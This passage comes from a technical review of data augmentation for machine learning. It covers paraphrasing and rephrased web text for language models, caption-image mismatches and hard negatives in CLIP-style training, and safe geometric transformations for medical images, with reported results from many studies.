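DeepL's back-translations gave the best results overall and stayed closest to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for the paraphrases. But closeness to the originals can't explain the whole ranking. GPT-4-turbo's back-translations had a similarity of only 0.15, which suggests a fault in either the translations or the measurement, yet they helped about as much as exact copies. Radliński and colleagues give one score per set-up, and the classes are small, so chance may account for some of the differences.

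Cegin and colleagues asked whether language models are worth their price. They ran 267,300 training runs on six datasets, using GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B to write new texts. The best of the older methods was contextual insertion, in which BERT predicts words to add at random places. For 100 examples per label and 15 new texts per example, insertion took 40 minutes and cost about $0.30, while paraphrasing with a language model took 70 minutes and cost about $5.

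The advantage of paraphrasing shrank as the number of real examples grew. With 5 to 20 examples per label, classifiers trained on paraphrases were up to 11% more accurate, in relative terms, than those trained on insertions. With 30 or more, the advantage was at most 4%. These figures are for training all of a classifier's parameters. For RoBERTa, usually the most accurate of the three classifiers, paraphrasing was significantly better in 51 comparisons and insertion in 25, and the rest showed no significant difference. When the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, insertion was better more often, in 72 comparisons to 49.

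They conclude that paraphrasing justifies its cost only with about 5 to 20 examples per label. Their comparison gave both methods the same number of new texts, not the same budget. One paraphrase cost as much as about 16 insertions, although extra insertions help only if they still add useful variety. For a small dataset, a difference of five dollars hardly matters, and paying people to label more examples could easily cost more.

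### Replacing real examples and adding to them

A set of generated texts can lack variety even if each text is well written. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters in two tasks, answering questions about long stories and completing short ones. For each task they generated seven training sets and measured their variety as

variety = number of different five-word sequences / total number of five-word sequences

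They made the questions less varied by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and made the stories less varied by giving the language model fewer topics. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

In the main experiment, more varied generated sets led to a lower loss on real test data. But every generated set produced worse models than the same number of real examples. With the training set size fixed, replacing just 10% of the real examples with generated ones raised the loss.

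The generated stories were more varied than the real ones, so a lack of variety can't explain why they did worse. Zhu and colleagues blame a shift in distribution, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data was between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories but only about 0.01 for the generated questions. Yet the most varied stories were also the furthest from the real ones, and models trained on them still did better than models trained on less varied stories. The generated questions were instead too narrow, with even the most varied set covering only a small part of the range of real questions.

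Adding generated examples to a small real set gave better results than replacing real examples, but only for the questions. Adding generated questions to 2,204 real examples lowered the loss, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse once generated questions made up about 80% of the data. When generated stories were added to 2,000 real ones, the models gradually got worse as the share of generated stories grew.

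Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, added paraphrases to a task in which the model has to write text. Each training example pairs a video of someone signing with a written translation. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of the translation, and the video stayed the same. Some of its output was almost identical to the original and some was too free, so the researchers filtered it. They averaged four measures of overlap in letters and words, and kept a paraphrase only if

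0.3 ≤ average similarity ≤ 0.95

The filter removes near-copies and very loose rewrites, but it can't reliably detect changes in meaning. Dropping "not" from a long sentence leaves almost all its letters and words in place, while the filter could reject a faithful paraphrase that uses entirely different words. The researchers call the filter important but report no run without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

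They trained on the originals and paraphrases together, then on the originals alone. BLEU, the score in the next table, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a single reference translation.

| Dataset | Share of sentences that are unique | BLEU without paraphrases | BLEU with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German weather forecasts | 80% | 9.56 | 10.33 |
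| Greek laboratory recordings | 3% | 94.38 | 92.22 |
| Argentinian videos | 96% | 1.18 | 1.19 |

The Greek dataset repeats only 331 different sentences, so a model scores best by memorising them. Learning other ways to say the same thing lowers its score. In the Argentinian data, half the words in the vocabulary occur only once, and paraphrases that keep those words don't give the model any new examples of how to sign them.

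Some of the loss on the Greek data may come from the scoring. When GPT-5.2 rated how well the translations kept the meaning, paraphrases raised the average rating from 7.72 to 8.77 on the Greek data and from 2.51 to 3.65 on the German. However, the paraphraser and the judge are both OpenAI models, so the ratings may be biased towards a style the models share. Dal Bianco and colleagues recommend confirming the result with human raters.

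### Rephrased web text

Developers also use rewrites in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model learns to predict the rewritten text itself, so there is no separate label that could become wrong, but the model also learns any invented facts or uniform phrasing in the rewrites.

Maini and colleagues used the Mistral-7B model to rephrase web pages in passages of at most 300 tokens, because rephrasing longer passages often lost information. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, whose average accuracy on eight general tasks was 49.4% with 85 billion tokens of web text and an equal amount of rephrased text, compared with 47.3% with 170 billion tokens of web text alone. Rephrasing into questions and answers worked especially well, perhaps because many of the tests have that format.

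Training on the rephrased text alone also gave 49.4% on those tasks. But in a smaller experiment, models trained without real text became much worse at predicting several kinds of real writing, including books and philosophy papers. The rephrased text was clean and highly structured, and lacked many of the symbols, tags and styles found in real documents. In a test with a 350-million-parameter model, the older edits, synonym replacement and random deletion, did significantly worse than a mixture of real and rephrased text.

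Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Newly generated textbooks did worse. Training on them alone clearly raised the loss, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse than web text alone. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

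The benefit of simple paraphrasing may disappear in larger models. For *RePro* (2025), Yu and Xiong trained models of three sizes, either on good real text alone or on the same text plus an equal amount of rewritten text. The total number of training tokens was the same, so the real text repeated more often when used alone. These are average accuracies on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

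| Model size (parameters) | Real text only | With prompted paraphrases | With RePro rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.367 |

The prompted paraphrases, in the style of Wikipedia, helped the smallest model and harmed the largest. Yu and Xiong think larger models suffer more when rewrites lack variety or stray from the original text. Their own method trains a small language model to rewrite a text x as x′, using the reward

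r = 3[Q(x′) − Q(x)] + M + S + L

Q is an automatic quality rating. M is 1 if the meaning is similar enough, S is 1 if the layout stays the same, and L is 1 if the rewrite is at most 25% longer than the original. Otherwise, each is 0.

Removing M, S and L lowered the 400-million-parameter model's score from 0.217 to 0.195. This is good evidence that higher quality alone isn't enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of meaning from the effects of layout and length. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also found that prompting the rewriting model without training it lowered the recovery ratio, the study's measure of benefit, from 79% to 39%.

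### Which formats and mixtures work?

The format of a rewrite can matter more than the size of the model that writes it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half of each mixture was text from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web pages, and the other half was rewritten from the same source. They compared the mixtures with FineWeb-HQ alone and with DCLM, the best web collection they tested. Scores are averages over 12 tests, out of 100:

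| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.82 |
| DCLM alone | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ with textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| FineWeb-HQ with Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| FineWeb-HQ with tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb-HQ with tables | 14.83 |
| FineWeb-HQ with mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Training on Wikipedia-style paraphrases worked better than training on the original text, but a better choice of web pages would have helped more. The structured formats beat both. Part of their advantage may come from resembling the tests, since the largest gains were in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the mixture with tables scored 7.66, below DCLM's 9.25.

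Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rephrased text worked best, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80%. The studies used different measures, so developers can't treat either percentage as a general rule. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts many kinds of real text, which favours keeping plenty of real text in training. Niklaus and colleagues measured how often a model answers questions correctly, and their structured formats present facts in a form close to those questions.

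Neither study found that a much larger model writes better training data. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a rewriter with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better. For most prompts in the later study, rewriters with more than 1 billion parameters brought little improvement.

Rewriting poor text also helps little unless the rewrites are mixed with good real text. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Portuguese web pages. Adding rewrites raised its average score by 3.4 points when the pages were good and by 0.5 when they were poor. Niklaus and colleagues likewise gained only 0.8 points by mixing poor English pages with their rewrites. But when they mixed rewritten poor pages with good real ones, the score was 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good pages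 alone.

Even with good Portuguese pages, rewriting lowered the general-knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the rewrites distorted facts or added noise, but they ran each experiment only once, so this explanation needs further testing. The overall gain is also hard to interpret, because the model without rewrites trained on the same 10 billion tokens four times, while the model with rewrites had about 40 billion different tokens.

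### Faulty mathematics problems

When a language model rewrites a mathematics problem, the original answer can easily become wrong. For example, if six friends share 24 sweets equally, each gets four. If the rewrite changes six friends to five but keeps four as the answer, the problem has a wrong label, like those that EDA produces.

Niklaus and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how much such faults matter in training. They inspected 1,000 mathematics texts from each of two rewriting models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 text had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of the SmolLM2 texts had a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher, averaging 16.55 across four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

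The researchers attribute this to the uniformity of Qwen 3's output. Of its 1,000 texts, 115 began with the same wording, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Across several rewriting models, more uniform output was associated with lower scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.29).

These results suggest that missing solutions do limited harm in pretraining, but Niklaus and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong ones. They note that well-formatted text can still contain bad arithmetic. Wrong answers would probably do more harm when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of problems, where the answer serves as the label.

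### Model collapse and narrow coverage

Model collapse is a decline that occurs when developers train a model on the output of an earlier model, then train the next one on the new model's output, and so on. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one text in 1,000 is in an unusual dialect, and a model reproduces it at exactly that rate. A sample of 1,000 generated texts will still contain none with probability

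0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the next model trains only on that sample, it will have no examples of the dialect to learn from, and neither will its successors. Including real text in every round would keep supplying them. Zhu and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which keeping the real data and adding each round of generated text to it prevented collapse. However, they also cite a study in which even 1% generated data did lasting harm.

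Most of the experiments above involve a single round, in which a language model rewrites real text and another model trains on the result. The rewrites can do harm by changing meanings or lacking variety, even when no losses build up over repeated rounds. Some researchers also call damage from a single round "collapse". Kang and colleagues found no such decline with rephrased text at the sizes they tested, though their results with generated textbooks resembled what those researchers predict.

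Generated examples can also fail because they cover too few situations. This problem appears in alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude on cases like those in one behavioural test. Scores improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs did help, which suggests that the failure came from narrow coverage rather than from the data being unrealistic.

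## What goes wrong when an image or its caption is changed alone?

Changing only the image or only the caption can make the caption false, so the model trains on a mismatched pair. For example, mirroring a photograph makes a caption false if it describes something as being on the left. Developers also write false captions on purpose, to train models to notice small differences in wording. But a model trained this way may learn to give any edited caption a low score, even one that still fits the picture.

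### How image-text training works

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known image-text model. It uses one network to turn an image into an embedding and another to do the same for a caption. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

Write s(x, y) for the similarity between image x and caption y. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, set out the loss for a batch of m pairs. The part that matches images to captions is

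−(1/m) Σᵢ log [ exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, yⱼ) ]

The fraction approaches 1 when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second part of the same form matches captions to images.

The caption therefore does the job of a label. It contains far more detail than a class name, so fewer transformations preserve it:

| Change to the picture | Class label, still correct | Caption, now false |
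|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | "lamp" | "a lamp to the left of a bed" |
| Colour change | "car" | "a red car" |
| Crop that cuts out the bicycle | "woman" | "a woman beside a bicycle" |

### How much do mismatched pairs cost?

In *SIGMA*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often flipping an image causes a mismatch with its text. SIGMA is a program that marks which parts of a photograph someone has altered with an AI image editor, using the original, the edited version and the written instruction for the edit, such as "remove the cat". During training, the researchers mirrored half of the picture pairs, along with the correct answers, but left the instructions unchanged. In a mirrored pair, an instruction that mentioned the cup on the left therefore referred to the wrong side.

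In four large collections of edited images, 5.7% of the samples had wording that would become false if the images were flipped. Flipping half of the samples therefore left about 2.9% with text that didn't match the images. Zhuang and colleagues retrained the model without flipping those samples, then tested both versions against changes that people had marked by hand in 3,000 image pairs. The F1 score rose from 77.4% to 78.7% on pairs from one collection and from 72.1% to 72.6% on pairs from another. When the results were split by type of edit, the score rose in 14 of 16 comparisons and fell by less than a point in the other two, both for background changes.

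These gains are fairly large for correcting under 3% of the samples. By comparison, adding the entire component that processes instructions raised the program's average F1 on five other test sets by only 1.0 point. However, the researchers report only one score for each version, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) tested deliberate mismatches between images and text. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, pairing each picture with a short text that contained its class name. They altered the pictures with RandAugment, and the text either left out the alteration, named it correctly or named a different one.

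| Description of the alteration | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five out-of-distribution sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 50.7% |
| Correct | 79.4% | 51.4% |
| Wrong | 73.1% | 47.2% |

The wrong descriptions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points, even though the class names were still correct. Leaving the description out lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with including the correct one. A caption therefore doesn't need to mention every change to its picture, but it should stay true. Mismatches were presumably much more common in this experiment than in SIGMA's training data, and a text built around a class name is simpler than an ordinary caption, so the loss may be a different size there.

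Oh and colleagues blend image-text pairs by mixing the features that the two networks produce, in the same proportions for images and texts, much as mixup for text blends embeddings. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, state that methods such as mixup, which blends pixels, disrupt the match between image and text. Yet in their experiments, a standard recipe that includes mixup and RandAugment raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 83.05% to 84.10%. That test used class labels, and they don't compare caption matching with and without the recipe, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the disruption.

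### Protecting or rewriting the caption

A developer can prevent mismatches by skipping a transformation when the caption depends on what it would change, or by rewriting the caption to fit. Yi, Uzkent and colleagues (2023), in *Augment the Pairs*, tried both for phrase grounding, in which a model has to find the object that each phrase in a caption refers to. They added these rules to the training of an existing model, MDETR:

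- **Colour:** change the colours only if the caption has no colour words.
- **Flip, skipping:** mirror the picture only if the caption contains neither "left" nor "right".
- **Flip, rewriting:** mirror the picture and exchange the two words, using a list of forms such as "leftmost" and "right-side". Leave the picture alone if the list doesn't cover its caption.

Simpler repairs can introduce new errors. Deleting "red" from "the red car" makes the caption true again after a colour change, but the caption may then fit several cars when the recorded answer is only one of them. Replacing every "left" with "right" would turn "the last slice left" into nonsense.

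The scores below are average precision, out of 100, for models trained on small images. Referring expressions are descriptions people wrote to pick out one object in a picture, such as "the man on the right".

| Augmentation | Flickr30k captions | Referring expressions | GQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| Blur | 32.8 | 27.1 | 19.0 |
| Colour, with the rule | 32.4 | 29.6 | 20.2 |
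| Flip, skipping | 34.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Flip, rewriting | 34.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| Randomly hidden pixels | 34.5 | 29.8 | 20.6 |

Rewriting the caption beat skipping the flip by 5.7 points on referring expressions, where directions are often essential, and made little difference on the other two datasets. Skipping avoids false captions, but the model never trains on a mirrored picture with a corrected caption. The colour rule has the same drawback. About 49% of the training captions contain a colour word, so those pairs never receive a colour change, and Yi and colleagues blame this for the rule's modest gains.

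Using larger images and a combination of their augmentations improved on MDETR by 0.5 points on Flickr30k, 3.3 on referring expressions and 1.0 on GQA. These results show that careful augmentation helps, but they don't measure the harm from careless augmentation. Measuring that would require training another model on flipped pictures with unchanged captions.

### Why flips don't explain every left-right error

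Image-text models are poor at telling left from right. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten of them with photographs of two objects. Each model compared a photograph and its mirror image with a caption describing the objects' positions. After the researchers corrected for a general preference for unflipped photographs, the models scored between 47% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

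Flipping training pictures can make "left" useless as a clue if half the pictures then contradict it, but flips don't seem to explain the results for at least two of the ten models. Those two are original CLIP models from OpenAI, whose 2021 paper lists a random square crop as the only image augmentation used in training. A crop can remove an object, but it can't swap the left and right positions of two objects. Before blaming flips, it's therefore worth checking whether the model's developers used them.

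Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found two other causes. To isolate what an embedding contains about left and right, they took half the difference between the embedding z of a picture I and that of its mirror image FI:

z⁻(I) = ½[ z(I) − z(FI) ]

Anything that is the same in both embeddings cancels out. In clean photographs of two objects, a simple classifier could identify the arrangement from z⁻ with 77% to 99% accuracy. Comparing captions with pictures didn't reveal the arrangement, because the difference between "left" and "right" captions pointed in an almost unrelated direction. In artificial pictures where only the arrangement varied, most models lost this information earlier, when they condensed the features of many small patches into one embedding.

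Correct captions alone did not teach models to tell left from right. The researchers trained 24 models from scratch on about 374,000 images, and for some models every caption included a true spatial relation. Average accuracy on left and right was 50.0%, and making half the relations false had no measurable effect. The embeddings of "left" and "right" captions remained almost identical, probably because the two words occur in nearly the same contexts and training rarely requires the model to distinguish them.

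The harm from a mismatched caption therefore seems to depend on whether the model uses the falsified word. These models hardly used "left" and "right", so false captions did little harm. In phrase grounding, the model has to use such words to find the correct object, and how flips were handled made a clear difference.

More targeted training may help somewhat. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite a 2023 study that raised CLIP's accuracy from 49% to about 56% by fine-tuning it on artificial scenes, with each scene in the same batch as its left-right swap. Their own method needs no training and calculates each object's position from the patch features. It raised accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% when it was given the two objects and the relation to look for.

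### Captions edited to be wrong

Most mismatched captions in a training batch describe completely different scenes. A model can rule them out by checking which objects are present, without learning how the objects relate. This may be why CLIP can confuse a man in a red shirt beside a grey horse with a man in a grey shirt beside a red horse.

Hard negative captions are meant to correct this. They are slightly edited captions that no longer fit the image, such as one with the two colours exchanged. Some methods add a separate loss for each image x, its true caption y and the edited caption yⁿ:

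−log [ exp s(x, y) / ( exp s(x, y) + exp s(x, yⁿ) ) ]

This loss is small only when the true caption scores well above the false one. Training correctly labels the edited caption as false, just as a counterfactual text edit comes with a new label. But if every edited caption in training is false, a model can reduce the loss by detecting signs of editing instead of comparing the caption with the image.

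Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, found behaviour that fits this explanation. They tested models with hard positive captions, which are slightly edited captions that still fit the image. One photograph showed brown grass, and the researchers counted "chestnut grass" as an equally true description. The models gave these similarity scores:

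| Caption | CLIP | CLIP trained with hard negatives | CLIP trained with hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Plain CLIP ranked the false caption "blue" above the true caption "brown". Training with hard negatives corrected that order but ranked "chestnut", which was also true, last. Training with both kinds of edit gave the two true captions the highest scores.

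### Testing models on true rewordings

Kamath and colleagues built a test of about 56,000 examples to see how common this is. Each example has an image, its original caption and two edited captions, one false and one true. Some edits replace a word or phrase. In a caption about a cutting board "next to" a pan, the false edit changes "next to" to "far from", and the true edit changes it to "near". Other edits swap parts of the caption. The false edit of "the crouched cat and the open door" is "the open cat and the crouched door", while the true edit only reverses the order of the two phrases.

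The table gives three measures. The first is how often the original caption scores above the false one, which is all that earlier tests checked. The second is how often both true captions score above the false one. The third, brittleness, is how often the false caption scores between the two true ones, so that the model ranks only one of two correct descriptions above it. NegCLIP, SVLC and DAC-LLM are earlier versions of CLIP trained with hard negatives, and the last two models in the table are the researchers' own.

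| Model | Replaced: original above false | Replaced: both above false | Replaced: brittleness | Swapped: both above false | Swapped: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% | 61.6% | 20.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 61.1% | 21.6% |
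| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
| Hard negatives and positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first measure to the second, which was 38.7 points for DAC-LLM and 14.9 for plain CLIP. The drop overstates the damage, because the second measure is harder to satisfy and random guessing would also drop by 16.7 points. On the second measure, DAC-LLM still scored slightly above plain CLIP. Most of DAC-LLM's apparent progress on replaced words was therefore illusory, but the model had not become worse overall.

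Brittleness is better evidence of harm. When words were replaced, it rose from 23.2% for CLIP to about 40% for SVLC and DAC-LLM, which is worse than guessing. But across seven earlier models and both kinds of edit, brittleness was higher than CLIP's in 10 of the 14 comparisons, not all of them.

Hard negative training can also lower the scores of unedited captions. In the replacement test, DAC-LLM's average similarity score for original captions was 0.160, compared with 0.234 for CLIP. Developers use such scores to filter image-caption pairs from the web and to rate generated pictures, so a threshold chosen for CLIP could reject many correct pairs if applied to DAC-LLM's scores.

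### Adding edits that are still true

The researchers addressed this by training on both kinds of edit. They had a language model, LLaMA-2, slightly reword each of 591,753 captions without changing its meaning, then paired each caption with this true edit and a false one. Compared with training on false edits alone, this lowered brittleness by 4.1 points on replaced words and 2.2 points on swaps. It also lowered accuracy on the older, easier replacement test by 4.9 points, as one would expect if part of that accuracy came from detecting edits.

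With only true edits, the model ranked both true captions above the false one in 49.8% of replacement cases, compared with 58.0% with both kinds of edit. The model given only true edits had apparently made the opposite mistake, learning that edits never change the meaning. People reached 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps, so even the best combination fell far short of human performance.

The true edits also have to be small and varied. When SVLC's developers added loose paraphrases to its training, the model ranked both true captions above the false one about as often as before on replacements, but on swaps the rate fell from 61.6% to 45.4%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that paraphrases differ too much from the original to show which small changes are harmless. Training on one kind of small edit did not transfer well to another. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on replacements,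 and one trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on swaps. Joshi and He found a similar limit when they trained text models on a single type of counterfactual edit.

### False captions that need no picture

Some hard negatives are easy to reject without the image. For example, "the open cat and the crouched door" is an unlikely caption for any photograph. If many false captions are this odd, a model can score well on a test, or reduce its training loss, by recognising strange language.

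In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues showed that models that received only the text outperformed the leading image-text models on nearly all earlier benchmarks. They therefore had a language model write more fluent and plausible false captions, then filtered the examples to reduce the remaining text-only clues. But Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite a 2025 study in which benchmarks of this kind could often still be solved without the image. Their own left-right test avoids this problem by comparing two pictures with the same caption, so the wording alone can't favour either picture.

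SugarCrepe also has no hard positives, so a model can do well on it by penalising edits. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe++, adds a second true caption with different wording, such as "the cat is being chased by a dog" for a dog chasing a cat. A model succeeds only if both true captions score above the false one. Peleg and colleagues compared results on the two benchmarks:

| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped | SugarCrepe++, replaced | SugarCrepe++, swapped |
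|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 62.7% | 69.5% | 45.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 43.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 32.2% |
| CLIC | 84.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 61.5% |

DAC-LLM had the highest score of these models on SugarCrepe replacements, but on SugarCrepe++ it scored 15.8 points below plain CLIP on replacements and 13.5 below on swaps. This is stronger evidence of harm than the earlier test, because the model did worse than the one it started from on the same measure. The true captions in SugarCrepe++ differ more from the originals, which may be why a model sensitive to wording does so badly on them. NegCLIP improved on both benchmarks, so hard negatives don't always cause this harm, though it may have benefited from training on captions from the same source as the tests.

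CLIC, the method that Peleg and colleagues propose, changes the picture and the caption together. It works as follows:

1. Join two unrelated photographs into one picture.
2. Make a true caption from the first sentence of each photograph's description, and a second by reversing the order of those sentences.
3. Make two more true captions from other sentences in the descriptions.
4. Make a false caption by exchanging a word between the two first sentences, usually for one of the same grammatical type.

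The model therefore trains on several true captions that differ in wording or order, and a false one that uses the same words as a true one. Every second training step uses ordinary single photographs to keep the model from drifting too far from the original CLIP. The version in the table beat plain CLIP on both benchmarks. But when tested on captions alone, without the pictures, it was slightly worse than CLIP at recognising which two had the same meaning, scoring 57.6% against 60.5% on replacements and 23.1% against 25.9% on swaps.

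## What domain knowledge shows whether a transformation is safe?

The most useful knowledge is how the data were produced and which features determine the label. A transformation is probably safe if the same process could have produced the altered example with the same label. Experts can use this test to find many wrong labels before training. It predicts accuracy less well, because some transformations that experts reject improve a model and some that they accept harm it.

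### Six properties to check

A transformation can disturb at least six statistical properties of a dataset:

| Property | Question about the process | Usually safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Did the subject have a fixed top or left side? | Turning a tissue slide | Turning a handwritten 6 |
| Physical scale | Does a pixel always cover the same distance? | Enlarging a street photograph | Enlarging a blood cell whose size identifies it |
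| Colour and intensity | Do they come from the object, or from the light, stain or camera? | Changing the shade of a stain | Removing the redness of inflamed skin |
| Noise and texture | Does the instrument produce noise like this, and could it hide the relevant detail? | Adding grain to a night photograph | Blurring away tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram |
| Class frequencies | Will the labels be as common in use as in training? | Altering every class equally often | Adding many copies of a rare disease |
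| Correlations between parts | Can these parts occur together? | Shifting the whole picture | Pasting a boat into a living room |

Whether a transformation is safe also depends on the task. The left and right retinas are roughly mirror images, so *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* flipped every right-eye image to look like a left eye. This does no harm when a model predicts the patient's sex, but it would make the labels wrong for a model that distinguishes left eyes from right.

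### Orientation and left-right labels

Rotation is usually safe for overhead photographs because an aircraft can fly over a house from any direction. The angle of tissue on a microscope slide depends on how someone prepared it, and *Multi-Class Classification of Breast Cancer Subtypes Using ResNet Architectures on Histopathological Images* gives this as the reason for flipping training images. Digits and everyday objects, however, have a usual orientation, as the asymmetry tests on MNIST and ModelNet40 confirmed.

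Medical scans need more care because left and right can be part of the label. A segmentation program outlines each organ in a scan and names it. If training mirrors a scan but keeps the old labels, the kidney that now lies on the right carries the label "left kidney". nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, mirrors training scans by default. *Trade‐off of different deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation approaches for treatment planning* reports that a model often confused children's left and right eyes and optic nerves, and sometimes their kidneys, and attributes these errors to this setting.

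When mirroring would make labels wrong, developers can turn it off or swap the labels. *Segmentation of 71 Anatomical Structures* mirrored 86 training scans once and swapped the left and right labels, which doubled the training set while keeping the labels correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, did the same with videos of eye movements. In one form of vertigo, the direction the eyes twist shows which ear is affected. Mirroring a video reverses the twist, so a left-ear case becomes a correct example of a right-ear case. A classifier trained this way labelled 94.2% of video segments correctly, though that figure doesn't show how much the mirroring contributed.

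Training without mirroring can make a model less accurate for patients with rare anatomy. About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the chest and abdominal organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. To imitate such patients, Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, mirrored CT scans and gave them to two segmentation models trained without mirroring. Rassekh then mirrored the resulting outlines back and compared them with the outlines from the original scans using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

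The average score was close to 0 for the spleen and gallbladder, and between 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In one scan, both models labelled the spleen as liver and the liver as spleen. They evidently relied on where organs usually lie. Training on mirrored scans with exchanged labels might prevent this failure, since such a scan correctly represents a patient with situs inversus.

### Geometric changes to chest X-rays

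Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, and large rotations produce images that no hospital would take. Elgendi, Nasir and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Image Augmentation in Deep Learning Networks for Detecting COVID-19*, tested four combinations of geometric changes from earlier studies. They trained 17 networks on three datasets of 100 to 474 X-rays. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

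| Largest rotation | Other changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | None | 0.51 |
| 10° | Mirroring, shifts | 0.49 |
| 30° | Mirroring | 0.48 |
| 15° | Mirroring, shifts, scaling, shear | 0.47 |
| 90° | Shifts, shear | 0.44 |

The 90-degree combination lowered validation accuracy significantly on all three datasets. The losses from the 10-degree combination were small enough to be due to chance. Since every combination makes several changes at once, the results don't show which change lowered accuracy.

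Elgendi and colleagues also retrained an earlier COVID-19 detector without its augmentation, which had rotated images by up to 3 degrees and enlarged them by up to a factor of two. Accuracy on 5,854 X-rays rose from 93.4% to 98.0%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 58 of those X-rays showed COVID-19, and a program that never reported the disease would score 99.0%. The comparison mainly measures false alarms, which probably also depend on class frequencies, since half of the training images showed COVID-19, compared with 1% of the test images.

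Rahman, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested each change separately in a larger and more recent study, *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches Using Chest Radiographs for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. They used X-rays from 21,817 hospital admissions to predict which patients would need intensive care or die within 24 hours. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who deteriorated than to one who did not. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

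| Augmentation | Average AUC of ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.684 |
| Random noise | 0.685 |
| Mirroring | 0.671 |
| Rotation by up to 15° | 0.666 |

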